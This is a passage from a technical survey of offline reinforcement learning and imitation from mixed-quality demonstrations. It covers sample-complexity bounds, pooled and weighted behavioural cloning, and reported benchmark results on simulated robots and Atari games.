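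Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic method is optimal here too and that their analysis is too loose. In a contextual bandit, the smaller penalty on a common action is enough to make the method choose it over a rare one. In a longer task, the comparison also includes the estimated values of the next states, which can favour the rare action. They overcome this difficulty in one small example with three steps, two states per step and two actions. Their proof treats states where the wrong action loses a lot of value separately from states where it loses less than about √((C*−1)/N).

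Xie and colleagues later removed the mismatch in horizon dependence. Their method comes within ε of the optimal return after about H³·S·C*/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound when C* is at least 2. But this rate holds only for ε below H^−2.5. With 100 steps, ε must be below 0.00001, on a return of up to 100.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with a simpler method, pessimistic value iteration with a penalty based on how much the next state's estimated value varies. The method does not split the data into a separate part for every step. For 1,000 states, 100 steps, C* = 4 and a gap of 10, the formula gives 40 million episodes, while the standard cloning guarantee gives one million expert episodes for the same gap. Both figures leave out constants, which can be very large. In the discounted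 version of the theorem, a sufficient constant is about three million. The formulas therefore show how the requirements scale, but they are not useful for planning a dataset.

Li and colleagues also replace C* with a clipped coefficient:

C*_clipped = max over (s,a) of min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / d^B(s,a)

Suppose a task has 100 states, and the optimal policy spends 90% of its time on one state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data. The ordinary ratio at this pair is 90, but the clipped ratio is 1. A dataset of 100,000 entries has about 1,000 samples of the pair, which may be enough no matter how often the policy visits it.

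The earlier derivation shows that clipping weakens the bound on the average penalty only slightly. A pair with d* above 1/S makes up at least 1/(S·C*_clipped) of the data, so it adds at most d*·√(S·C*_clipped/N) to the average penalty, and all such pairs together add at most √(S·C*_clipped/N). The clipped coefficient can fall to about 1/S if the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state, though Li and colleagues warn that real data often do not look like this. It is still infinite if the data lack a pair that the optimal policy visits.

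Neither paper settles the conjecture. Xie and colleagues consider only values of C* that exceed 1 by a constant, and the bounds of Li and colleagues grow with the clipped coefficient itself, not with its distance from 1. Their lower bound does not refute the conjecture, because data with a clipped coefficient near 1 can have a much larger C*.

### When the data miss the optimal policy

As C* grows, the lower bounds rise until they reach a constant fraction of the largest possible loss. When C* is infinite, no general guarantee is possible. For example, suppose a log contains only plays of an arm that gives a reward of 1/2, and a second arm, absent from the log, either always gives 1 or always gives 0. A learner that picks the second arm with probability p loses (1−p)/2 on average if that arm gives 1, and p/2 if it gives 0. One of these losses is at least 1/4, however many plays the log contains.

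Even a finite C* can be too large to be useful if the learner can explore. Xie and colleagues consider a learner that knows the behaviour policy and can also try actions itself. In the worst case it needs about H³·S·min{C*, A}/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions, compared with about H³·S·A/ε² for exploring from scratch. So in a task with four actions, a behaviour policy with C* = 20 may save no episodes.

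An imitator that also has expert data is safer because, if the offline data miss part of the expert's path, it can ignore them and keep the guarantee from the expert data alone. It needs no rewards, but it can only aim to match the expert, not outperform it.

A learner with rewards could instead pool both kinds of data, which makes the coefficient finite. However, if it ignores which data came from the expert, it loses the fast 1/N rate for the expert's part. In the running example, 100 expert and 900 offline pairs with C_B = 4 give a pooled coefficient of 3.08. If the expert is optimal, there are 100 states and each episode has one decision, the expert-only bound S/N is 1, which is uninformative, while the contextual-bandit bound for the pool is about 0.56. With ten times as much of both kinds of data, the expert-only bound falls to 0.10 and the pooled bound to 0.15. Pooling thus gives a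 better guarantee than the expert data alone when expert data are scarce, but a worse one when they are plentiful. The learner cannot tell from these formulas which bound is smaller, because it does not know C_B.

### Offline reinforcement learning against cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches directly. They assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1, as in a task that the learner either completes or fails. With H for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and leaving out logarithms, their bounds are

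cloning: gap ≲ (C*−1)·H/2 + S·H/N

pessimistic offline learning: gap ≲ √(C*·S·H/N) + C*·S·H/N

The first term of the cloning bound does not shrink with more data, because a cloner copies the behaviour policy's wrong actions along with its right ones. For 100 states, a horizon of 50 and a million samples, the cloning bound is 0.005 at C* = 1 and 0.255 at C* = 1.01. The offline-learning bound is about 0.076 in both cases.

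Kumar and colleagues prove that when C* is exactly 1, no method can improve on cloning in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. All the loss comes from states missing from the data, and rewards recorded in other states give no information about them. But C* can exceed 1 even if the expert is optimal, for example if episodes start from different states in deployment than in the data.

They also argue that rewards help when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to move precisely at a narrow doorway. A learner can use rewards to find that many actions in the room are good enough, while a cloner tries to reproduce the expert's choices everywhere. Their proof assumes that every state-action pair appears often enough in the data, which is rarely true of demonstrations.

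The offline learner in the experiments is conservative Q-learning, a neural-network method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. The table gives success rates on three simulated multi-stage robot tasks. The noisy data come from a scripted expert with added noise and include failed attempts. All datasets for a task are the same size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline learning, expert data, untuned | Offline learning, expert data, tuned | Offline learning, noisy data |
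|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data helped far more than the choice of algorithm, probably because they show mistakes and what follows them, and the rewards let the learner tell good continuations from bad ones. The theory offered for this result is weak. Kumar and colleagues derive a gap on the order of √H for noisy data, against H for cloning, but the number of samples cancels out of the leading term at the setting they choose. A bound of √H is also larger than any possible loss, since the total reward is at most 1.

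On expert data, the results depend heavily on tuning. Across 11 comparisons, including mazes and human demonstrations of hand movements, untuned offline learning beat cloning once, tied once at zero and lost nine times. After tuning, which used only the recorded data, it led in eight, though several of these leads are within the margin of error. It still lost on opening a door, by 79.1% to 86.3%, and in a large maze, where it never succeeded and cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time. When the large maze's data had more varied starting positions, offline learning did better than cloning, but the scores were only 5.1% and 1.3%. All these comparisons favored cloning in one way, because Kumar and colleagues reported its best result from any point in training.

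In Huang and colleagues' 2025 table-leg experiment on a real robot, offline reinforcement learning also did better than cloning the same runs, even though the rewards only marked which steps came from the expert.

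## Copying the pooled data: when extra demonstrations help and when they hurt

If the offline data contains no rewards, the simplest way to use it is to copy it. Pooled cloning merges it with the expert data and runs behavioural cloning on the combined set, as if one demonstrator had produced all of it. In a tabular task, the learner chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the pooled data for that state.

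Li and colleagues, whose restatement of the expert-only bound served as the baseline earlier, analyse this method too. In their model, each of the N+M episodes in the pool comes from a deterministic expert with probability α and from the behaviour policy otherwise. (Here N and M count whole episodes.) With V^E and V^B for the two policies' returns, they prove that

imitation gap ≲ min{H, (1−α)(V^E − V^B) + |S|H² log(N+M)/(N+M)}

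The term with |S| is a sampling error, which shrinks as the pool grows, regardless of who produced the episodes. The other term is the behaviour policy's shortfall relative to the expert, multiplied by the fraction of episodes the behaviour policy produced, so adding more episodes in the same proportions does not reduce it. If the expert earns 90, the behaviour policy earns 50 and a tenth of the episodes are the expert's, this term is 0.9 × (90 − 50) = 36.

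Even rare mistakes can make the shortfall large. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, a later version of the same work, Li, Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall by about H² times the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The H² factor arises for the same reason as in ordinary cloning.

### Why more data do not remove the loss

Imagine an infinitely large pool, and let π^mix be the policy that takes each action in a state as often as this pool does. Pooled cloning approaches π^mix as the data grow. Its return follows from a short argument:

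1. At every step h, π^mix visits each state-action pair with probability α·d_h^E + (1−α)·d_h^B, exactly as often as the pool contains it. The states match at the first step because all episodes start from the same distribution. If the states match at one step, so do the pairs, because π^mix chooses actions in the pool's proportions. The next states then match too, because the same transition probabilities apply to everyone.
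2. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with these probabilities as the weights. The return of π^mix is therefore αV^E + (1−α)V^B.

Subtracting this from V^E gives exactly (1−α)(V^E − V^B) in every task of this kind. On average, π^mix does as well as choosing one policy at random for each whole episode, the expert with probability α and the behaviour policy otherwise. Training on more episodes only brings the clone's performance closer to that of π^mix.

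Li and colleagues also construct a task where the loss appears with a moderately sized pool. Each episode stays in its random starting state, where one action gives a reward of 1 per step and all others give 0. The expert always takes the rewarding action, and the behaviour policy always takes one particular wrong action. Once the pool has about as many episodes as there are states, the expected gap is at least half of (1−α)(V^E − V^B).

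With ten states, 100 expert episodes and 900 other episodes, a policy cloned from the pooled data gets only about a tenth of the expert's return. A policy cloned from the 100 expert episodes alone would be almost perfect, because the chance that they all miss a given state is below one in 30,000.

### When pooling has the better guarantee

Pooling multiplies the sampling term by α, because N/(N+M) = α. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, this saves (1−α)·|S|H²/N compared with the expert-only bound, and it costs (1−α)(V^E − V^B). The factor 1−α cancels, so the pooled bound is smaller exactly when

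V^E − V^B < |S|H²/N

Pooling helps only if the behaviour policy's shortfall from the expert is smaller than the maximum shortfall that the expert-only bound allows for a cloned policy. The amount of offline data affects only the size of the gain or loss.

In an example with 1,000 states and 100 steps, the behaviour policy earns 20 less than the expert. With 200,000 expert episodes, the expert-only bound is 50, and adding nine times as many offline episodes lowers it to 23. With a million expert episodes, the expert-only bound is 10, and adding nine times as many offline episodes raises it to 19. Episodes from the same demonstrators can therefore help early in data collection and hurt later.

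Li and colleagues identify two favourable cases. In the first, the behaviour policy equals the expert, and the bound is |S|H²/(N+M), so each offline episode counts as much as an expert one. The second is the training log of an agent that ends up at expert level, where they suggest the same holds approximately.

The other case is offline data that contain none of the states the expert visits. The bound is then |S|H²/N, the same as without the offline data, however bad the recorded actions are. By Kakade and Langford's identity, the performance gap depends on what the clone does in the expert's states, and there it has only the expert's labels to copy. This case requires offline episodes that start outside the expert's states. If all episodes start from the same distribution, as in the formal model, the two policies share states at the first step, and one wrong action there can lead the clone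 away from the expert's states.

### Which samples do the harm

These results lead Li and colleagues to sort samples by state and action:

| | State the expert visits | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's action | Helpful | In between |
| Another action | Harmful | In between |

Samples from states the expert doesn't visit matter only after the clone has left the expert's path. They might help it return, but the bound doesn't include this benefit because it already counts everything after an error as lost. The harm comes from wrong actions in states that the expert visits. Wei and colleagues' demonstrations of wrongly sorted blocks fit this pattern, since their labels are useful for grasping but harmful for placing.

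In the running example, all 1,000 entries are in the expert's states. Pooling raises the equivalent number of expert samples from 100 to 325, but the clone takes the expert's action only 32.5% of the time in the states it has seen.

Whether pooled cloning beats expert-only cloning depends on how often the learner guesses correctly. Suppose there are 500 equally common states with four actions each, and the learner guesses in states that are missing from its data. The 100 expert pairs cover about 18% of the states, and expert-only cloning picks the right action 39% of the time. The pool covers 86% of the states, but pooled cloning is right only 31% of the time. With 100 actions instead of four, guesses are almost always wrong, and pooled cloning is right 28% of the time, compared with 19% for expert-only cloning. The behaviour policy is right 25% of the time in both versions, and pooling helps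 only in the version where the behaviour policy is better than the expert-only clone.

A learner could also play the most frequent action in each state instead of copying the proportions. The outcome then depends on how the behaviour policy spreads its mistakes:

| Available actions | Behaviour policy's wrong choices | Right action's share of the pool | Largest share of a wrong action | Most frequent action |
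|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All on the other action | 32.5% | 67.5% | Wrong |
| Four | Spread evenly over three | 32.5% | 22.5% | Right |
| Four | All on one of the three | 32.5% | 67.5% | Wrong |

With two actions, a larger pool with the same mix makes the rule more likely to fail. The expert's action becomes more common only when more than a third of the pool comes from the expert, which requires more than 450 expert pairs alongside the 900 offline ones.

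With four actions and evenly spread mistakes, the behaviour policy acts completely at random, yet given many samples, the most frequent action is right in every state. Choosing the most frequent action is wrong nearly a fifth of the time with 100 entries in a state, and less than once in 10,000 times with 1,000 entries. The pool for 500 states has only two entries per state.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, point out that an existing method that concentrates on the most common behaviour fails when most of the data are not expert. Their method lets the learner replace each recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the whole policy more consistent. This suits near misses, such as a robot hitting an air-hockey puck slightly off-centre, but would not help with demonstrators who regularly choose an entirely different action.

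The pooled coefficient is 3.08 in all three rows of the table. A bounded coefficient means that the pool contains enough of the right pairs, but plain cloning also copies the other pairs in the pool. In the two rows where the most frequent action is wrong, the learner needs other information, such as which entries came from the expert. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on N + M/C_B, which is 325 here, but it applies to a weighted form of cloning that first tries to screen out the wrong actions.

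### One expert episode and two kinds of log

Li and colleagues tested pooled cloning on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The expert was an agent trained for a million steps, and the learner had one expert episode. In the replay-buffer setting, the offline data were all of the more than 1,000 episodes from the agent's training. In the noisy-expert setting, the offline data were ten clean expert episodes and five in which random actions replaced the expert's. The table gives average returns over five training runs, and its last row rescales them so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%.

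| Robot | Expert | Cloning, expert episode only | Pooled cloning, replay buffer | Pooled cloning, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,229 | 1,759 | 4,932 | 3,259 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,115 | 931 | 10,566 | 5,561 |
| Hopper | 3,589 | 2,468 | 3,241 | 558 |
| Walker2d | 5,082 | 1,738 | 4,462 | 518 |
| Average score | 100% | 38% | 92% | 35% |

The replay buffer helped on every robot. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent's fast progress, which left many expert-level episodes in the buffer, so the data came close to the case where the behaviour policy equals the expert.

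The noisy-expert data give the clearest evidence here that extra data can hurt plain cloning even when the concentrability coefficient is small. Ten of the 15 offline episodes are clean, so coverage is excellent (C_B is at most 1.5), and the data contain at least as many correct samples as ten extra expert episodes. Yet cloning the pooled data gave a return more than three quarters lower than cloning the expert data alone on Hopper, and about 70% lower on Walker2d.

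On Ant and HalfCheetah, however, the same kind of data raised the return substantially. Li and colleagues plotted the states in two dimensions and found that clean and noisy samples overlapped heavily for Hopper and Walker2d but much less for the other two robots. This pattern fits their classification, but they offered it to explain results they already had. Balance probably matters too, because Hopper and Walker2d fall over easily and a fall ends the episode.

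The later version of the work repeats the comparison on five Atari games. Expert-only cloning scored 32% on average, while pooled cloning scored 50% with replay data and 27% with noisy actions. Li and colleagues also tried image classification, which is imitation with a single step. The expert data were pictures in one style, such as sketches, and the offline data were correctly labelled pictures in five other styles. Pooling lowered average accuracy from 84.1% to 83.6%. In the tabular theory, correct labels on unfamiliar inputs do no harm, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so fitting the other styles can reduce its accuracy on the expert's style.

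### Half-trained agents and slow operators

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching*, ran both kinds of cloning as baselines on 11 simulated tasks. Pooling lost on eight and won on three. For the four walking robots, they combined five expert episodes with 1,000 from an agent whose training had stopped early:

| Robot | Expert-only cloning | Pooled cloning |
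|---|---|---|
| Ant | 51.3 | 98.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.3 | 42.8 |
| Hopper | 72.9 | 56.4 |
| Walker2d | 99.1 | 86.8 |

The expert share here is only 0.5%, so by the coin-toss argument a pooled clone should score about as well as the half-trained agent. Pooling helped on the two robots where expert-only cloning was weakest, as the comparison of the bounds suggests. It lowered scores much more on tasks with a simulated hand, where the 1,000 offline episodes came from an imitation policy. It cut the score for hammering a nail from 101 to 0.3.

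Demonstrations from people who are merely less skilled do much less damage. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used recordings from two experienced and two inexperienced operators of a simulated robot arm. The task was to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds. Adding an equal number of demonstrations from the inexperienced operators to those from the experienced ones raised the success rate at all four dataset sizes they tried. When there were 40 from experienced operators, adding 40 from inexperienced operators helped about as much as adding 18 from experienced ones.

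The inexperienced operators were mostly slow. Their demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average as the experienced pair's, so the policies that copied them often finished late. With a 25-second limit, a dataset from the inexperienced operators alone had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the experienced pair to reach the same success rate. With a 100-second limit, the factor fell to 1.11.

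Mixing the two groups' demonstrations still made them less useful. A half-and-half dataset had to be 13% larger than Guo and colleagues had calculated from the value of each group's demonstrations on their own. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the success rate was 57% for the experienced group's data, 52% for the inexperienced group's and 47% for the mixture. The coin-toss argument cannot explain why the mixture did worse than both groups, because under that argument a clone with unlimited data would score between them. With 100 demonstrations the sampling error is still large, and a mixture of styles is probably harder to learn than either style alone.

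Longer demonstrations also carry more weight in ordinary training, but weighting every demonstration equally did not remove the harm. Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with the explanation in earlier work that operators who move at different speeds give the learner different actions for the same situation.

This can also happen between skilled operators. With 40 demonstrations, policies that each copied one of two experienced operators did better than a policy that copied both, by a margin that would raise a 40% success rate to about 55%. The four-way classification assumes that the expert has one right action in each state, but two good operators can choose workable actions that conflict.

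## Weighting offline samples by how expert-like they are

A learner that knew how expert-like each sample in the pooled data was could give less weight to the wrong actions and still use the right ones. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) proposed two early methods that do this, both of which require confidence scores for the demonstrations. A learner with some expert data for comparison can estimate the weights itself.

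### The importance weight and its variance

The ideal weight is the ratio whose largest value is the pooled coefficient C_mix:

w(s,a) = d^E(s,a) / d^mix(s,a)

Statisticians call this an importance weight. Weighted cloning maximises the weighted average of log π(a|s) over the pool, and the weight cancels the pool's own distribution:

Σ d^mix(s,a) · w(s,a) · log π(a|s) = Σ d^E(s,a) · log π(a|s)

The right-hand side is the objective of cloning the expert with unlimited data, so in expectation the learner is trained to imitate the expert, however poor the rest of the pool is. In the running example, the expert's action has a weight of 1/0.325, or about 3.08, so the 325 correct entries together count as 1,000. Every other action has a weight of 0.

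Large weights make the result noisier, because fewer entries decide it. The mean weight over the pool is always 1, so the mean of w² shows how much the weights vary. A short derivation turns it into an average over the expert's pairs:

Σ d^mix · w² = Σ d^mix · w · (d^E/d^mix) = Σ d^E · w ≤ C_mix

The last step holds because no weight exceeds C_mix. The variance of the weights is therefore at most C_mix − 1. If the entries are independent, the weighted average of any quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most √(C_mix/(N+M)). Since (N+M)/C_mix equals N + M/C_B, this bound is the same as for N + M/C_B expert samples. In the running example, the bound is about 0.055, compared with 0.1 for the 100 expert pairs alone.

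The actual variance can be much lower than the bound. In the earlier log, only one run in 50 gets the final push right. If a tenth of the pool is expert data and the rest comes from that log, C_mix is about 8.5, but the mean of w² is only 1.07 because the weight is 1 at 99 of the 100 steps. Success still depends on the few correct pushes, so a low overall variance can be misleading.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

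The learner knows neither occupancy, and estimating each one separately works poorly when states have many dimensions. Li and colleagues instead train a classifier c(s,a) to tell expert pairs from the pool. They call the method WBCU, for weighted behavioural cloning with the union dataset. Each expert pair appears twice in training, once with a positive label and once as part of the pool, with a negative label. The classifier maximises

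Σ d^E · log c + Σ d^mix · log(1−c)

If the classifier is flexible enough, it can choose its output for each pair separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives d^E/c = d^mix/(1−c), and therefore

c/(1−c) = d^E/d^mix = w

An output of 0.5 means the pair is as common in the pool as in the expert's behaviour. In the running example, the best output for a right action is about 0.75. It cannot reach 1, because the pool contains expert data too. The learner then clones the pool with these weights, and can drop every entry whose weight is below a threshold δ.

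### Why a tabular classifier adds nothing

The derivation uses exact occupancies, but the learner only has samples. A classifier that stores a separate output for each pair learns the ratio of observed frequencies, d̂^E/d̂^mix. The cloning objective multiplies this weight by the pool's observed frequency, d̂^mix, which leaves d̂^E. With δ = 0, the method is then identical to cloning the expert data alone.

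A correct action that appears only in the offline data gets a weight of zero, because the classifier's training data includes it only with a negative label. In the running example, about 225 offline entries contain the expert's action, and none of them affects the learned policy. More offline data would not help, because the variance bound assumes known weights and the learner has no way to find them here.

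The learner therefore has to assume that similar pairs have similar weights. Li and colleagues describe each pair by a list of features φ(s,a) and use a logistic classifier, c = 1/(1 + exp(−⟨φ,θ⟩)), where ⟨φ,θ⟩ multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient in θ and adds the results. The weight is then exp(⟨φ,θ⟩), so an offline pair can get a high weight if its features resemble those of expert pairs.

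### A condition for recovering the good offline samples

Li and colleagues assume the features can separate good pairs from bad ones, meaning that some vector θ̄ gives a positive score ⟨φ,θ̄⟩ to every expert pair and every good offline pair, and a negative score to every bad offline pair. The classifier learns a different vector, θ*, because the good offline pairs have negative labels in training.

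Let the margin Δ(θ) be the lowest score of any good pair minus the highest score of any bad pair, and let 𝓛 be the classifier's training loss. The condition, which must hold at every step of the episode, is

√(2(𝓛(θ̄) − 𝓛(θ*))/τ) < Δ(θ̄)/L

In words, the ideal separator must fit the partly wrong training labels nearly as well as the learned classifier does, and the wider the margin, the more slack there is. The proof has three steps:

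1. The constant τ describes how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. At a distance x from θ*, the loss is higher by at least τx²/2, so θ̄ and θ* are no further apart than the left-hand side.
2. Between θ̄ and θ*, the margin shrinks by at most L per unit of distance.
3. The margin at θ* is therefore still positive, and the learned classifier scores every good pair above every bad one.

When the condition holds, a suitable threshold δ keeps all the good pairs and removes all the bad ones. A user cannot check the condition in practice, because it depends on the split between good and bad pairs, which the algorithm is meant to find. Li and colleagues verify the condition only in a toy example.

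The later version of the work, *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, renames the method ISW-BC and strengthens the theory. In the first version, a good offline pair was one that the expert policy had produced. In the later one, Li and colleagues count any pair with the expert's action in a state that the expert visits, whoever produced it. They also turn the recovery result into a bound on performance:

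imitation gap ≲ |S|H²/(N + M/μ)

N and M count episodes, and μ is the largest ratio of the expert's occupancy to the behaviour policy's at any step, so μ is at least C_B. In the earlier example with nine offline episodes per expert episode, pooling gave a bound of 23 with 200,000 expert episodes and 19 with a million. If μ is 4, weighting gives bounds of about 15 and 3, both below the corresponding expert-only bounds.

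The proof uses only the ranking of the pairs and a correctly placed threshold. Once the threshold removes the bad pairs, the clone copies the expert's action in every expert state that the remaining data cover, whatever the exact weights are. Any other score that ranked the pairs correctly would give the same guarantee. But because the right threshold is hard to know in advance, Li and colleagues set δ to 0 in their experiments, so bad pairs keep some weight. The theory also gives no method for finding suitable features.

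Neural networks can learn features, but a large network can also memorise its training pairs, which would make it fail as the tabular classifier did. The first version therefore adds a gradient penalty to the classifier's loss, which discourages large changes in output for small changes in input. Li and colleagues found the penalty crucial for WBCU on simulated robots and saw a similar effect for DemoDICE, a related method. The main text of the later version omits this experiment.

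### What DemoDICE and DWBC gain from biased weights

DemoDICE and DWBC, both from 2022, also clone with weights from a classifier, but their weights deliberately differ from the importance weight. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, restate DemoDICE's objective, which is to find the policy that minimises

KL(d^π ‖ d^E) + λ · KL(d^π ‖ d^mix)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if they are equal and infinite if the first contains a pair that the second lacks. The first term matches the expert, and the second keeps the policy near the pooled data. The solution is a form of weighted cloning with the weights

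w̃(s,a) = exp((log w(s,a) + γ·E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)) / (1+λ))

The function ν works like a value function, with high values for states from which the policy can go on to behave like the expert. An action can therefore gain weight by leading to a state s′ where ν is high, even if its own ratio w is low, whereas the weights in WBCU don't depend on the next state.

Dividing by 1+λ brings the weights closer together. If each episode has one decision and λ is 1, the weights within a state are proportional to √w. When the classifier in the running example gives right actions 100 times the weight of wrong ones, cloning weighted by w takes a wrong action 2% of the time. DemoDICE gives right actions only 10 times the weight, and its clone takes a wrong action 17% of the time. But its clone also depends less on a few entries with very large weights, which may be classifier errors.

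Li and colleagues object that biased weights may not recover the expert even with unlimited data. But for a deterministic expert, DemoDICE's bias would vanish if the occupancies were known exactly. The first divergence in its objective is infinite for any policy that takes a different action in a state the expert visits, so the expert's occupancy is the only possible solution. The bias matters in practice because a classifier's estimates of w are never exactly zero.

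DWBC, or discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning, trains the policy and the classifier together. The policy minimises

Σ_expert [η − κ/(c(1−c))] · (−log π) + Σ_offline [1/(1−c)] · (−log π)

while the classifier minimises

κ Σ_expert (−log c) + Σ_offline (−log(1−c)) − κ Σ_expert (−log(1−c))

The user chooses η and κ. The last term compensates for expert-like entries in the offline data, which would otherwise count as negative examples. The classifier also receives log π(a|s) as an input, so it can use what the policy has already learned, but its output may then no longer estimate a ratio of occupancies. An offline entry has a weight of 10 if c is 0.9 and still has a weight of 1 if c is 0, so DWBC never discards bad entries. A large η can outweigh them by making the policy rely mostly on the labelled expert data, but the policy then makes less use of the good offline data.

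Li and colleagues compared the methods on the robots and Atari games described earlier. The table shows average scores on the same scale as before.

| Task and offline data | Expert-only cloning | Pooled cloning | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, replay buffer | 38% | 92% | 94% | 44% | 94% |
| Robots, noisy expert | 38% | 35% | 49% | 62% | 69% |
| Atari, replay buffer | 32% | 50% | 48% | 7% | 50% |
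| Atari, noisy expert | 32% | 27% | 31% | 16% | 36% |

Weighting adds almost nothing on replay data. On noisy data, ISW-BC has the best average return across the robots, but DWBC beats it on Hopper, 3,317 to 2,624, and plain pooling is slightly ahead on Ant. The robot results fit the methods' objectives. Staying near the data works when the data are good, and DWBC, which relies on expert labels, scores only a little above expert-only cloning on replay data. That reliance cannot explain DWBC's Atari scores, which are far below those of expert-only cloning. ISW-BC raised average accuracy by about one percentage point in the image-classification test, where pooling had slightly lowered it.

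A comparison by another group is less favourable to the older methods. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them on eight simulated tasks, including driving, mazes and manipulation. Expert-only cloning succeeded 72% of the time on average, DemoDICE 70% and DWBC 67%. DemoDICE was much better than expert-only cloning at putting a lid on a box (82% against 55%), but much worse at pushing two blocks into two target zones (4% against 34%), a task with several workable strategies.

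*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) offers the general explanation that, when expert data are scarce, methods that select data by its resemblance to expert data miss useful behaviour that deviates from it. The paper's method, ILID, keeps behaviour that leads to states the expert visits. ILID averaged 75% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

### How much expert data benchmarks hide

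Some benchmarks mix expert runs into a much larger log. For example, *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) adds either 200 or 30 unlabelled expert trajectories, each 1,000 steps long, to a million other transitions. Expert data makes up a sixth of the first mixture and about 2.9% of the second, so the coefficient is at most 6 and about 34, respectively, whatever the other transitions contain.

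The learner also gets one labelled expert episode, without its actions. Even if the actions were included, the episode's 1,000 steps among 1.2 million transitions would only guarantee a coefficient of about 1,200. Almost all of the good coverage comes from unlabelled expert runs, which the learner has to identify.

The table gives average scores on four simulated robots, on a scale where the expert scores about 109. SMODICE weights states by an estimated density ratio, and IOSTOM matches the expert's transitions from one state to the next. TGE is the method of Qu and colleagues.

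| Other transitions | Hidden expert trajectories | Coefficient at most | SMODICE | IOSTOM | TGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 6 | 103 | 109 | 110 |
| Random | 30 | 34 | 28 | 100 | 103 |
| Medium quality | 200 | 6 | 72 | 109 | 112 |
| Medium quality | 30 | 34 | 64 | 97 | 106 |
| Medium quality | 0 | No limit | 65 | 67 | 81 |

A coefficient as high as 34 evidently does not seriously hinder the newer methods. The coefficient also does not determine how hard it is to separate expert data from the rest. With 200 hidden expert trajectories, SMODICE scores 103 when the rest of the data are random but only 72 when they are of medium quality, probably because medium-quality behaviour is harder to tell from the expert's.

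TGE compares logged data with the expert episode using a generative model's internal representation instead of density ratios. The model is trained on 32-step stretches of the logged data. Each stretch gets a reward that falls with the logarithm of its distance from the ten nearest expert stretches, and offline reinforcement learning then uses these rewards. Unlike a density ratio, the reward still distinguishes better from worse behaviour when none of the data overlap with the expert's. But it cannot supply actions missing from the data, and TGE scores well below the expert when the data contain no hidden expert runs.

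Resemblance can also be a poor guide to success. On a door-opening task, TGE scored 11, while the best ratio-based method scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that failed and successful attempts at the same stage can look more alike than two different stages of a successful attempt.

### Language critiques and estimated expertise

Yang and colleagues use hand-written rules based on knowledge of the task to turn each recorded state-action pair into a short text about the progress so far, whether the action is good and how to correct it. A small language model learns from the offline data to predict each pair's text. The policy then clones the expert data, with an added penalty when the text for the expert's action is less likely given the policy's action than given the expert's. The offline actions therefore never serve as labels for the policy.

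Adding critiques raised the average success rate on the eight tasks from 72% to 79%. Switching to a diffusion policy, the type in Wei and colleagues' block-sorting experiment, helped about as much. It averaged 79% with expert data alone and 83% with the critiques.

Much of the benefit comes from using rules to generate the texts. On the lid task, the simpler policy succeeded 80% of the time with rule-based texts but 55% with texts from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. With randomly shuffled texts, it succeeded 56% of the time. Newer models may write more accurate critiques.

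The method's guarantee assumes that the texts distinguish any two actions that differ in relevant features. It covers only states the expert visits, and it allows for the language model's errors. To evaluate the policy's actions in those states, the model probably needs offline data with a range of actions there, including bad ones.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do without a separate expert dataset. Their learner knows only which demonstrator produced each pair. They assume that demonstrator i's data follow the mixture

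d_i = e_i · d* + (1−e_i) · d_sub

where e_i is the demonstrator's unknown expertise, and all demonstrators share the same optimal occupancy d* and the same suboptimal one, d_sub. Pairs that are more common among the better demonstrators are then more likely to be optimal.

The method starts with random guesses for e_i and trains a score f(s,a), the probability that a pair is optimal, to predict who produced each pair. It then re-estimates e_i as the fraction of demonstrator i's pairs with a score above 0.5, and repeats. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score is the importance weight w multiplied by the share of optimal pairs in the pool. The data fit equally well if the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" are swapped, so an expert has to check a few pairs. Pan and colleagues use five, though one works about as well. The method then trains the learner in a simulator with −log(1−f) as the reward and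 keeps refining the score.

In tests with six demonstrators, either 50% or 10% of the pairs were optimal on average, so the coefficient was at most 2 or 10, respectively. In the 10% case, only 43% to 79% of the pairs the method first marked as optimal really were, but practice raised this to 88% to 99.9%. On one of four robots, the final policy beat an adversarial imitation method trained on only the optimal pairs, but it fell 16% to 20% short of that method on the other three.

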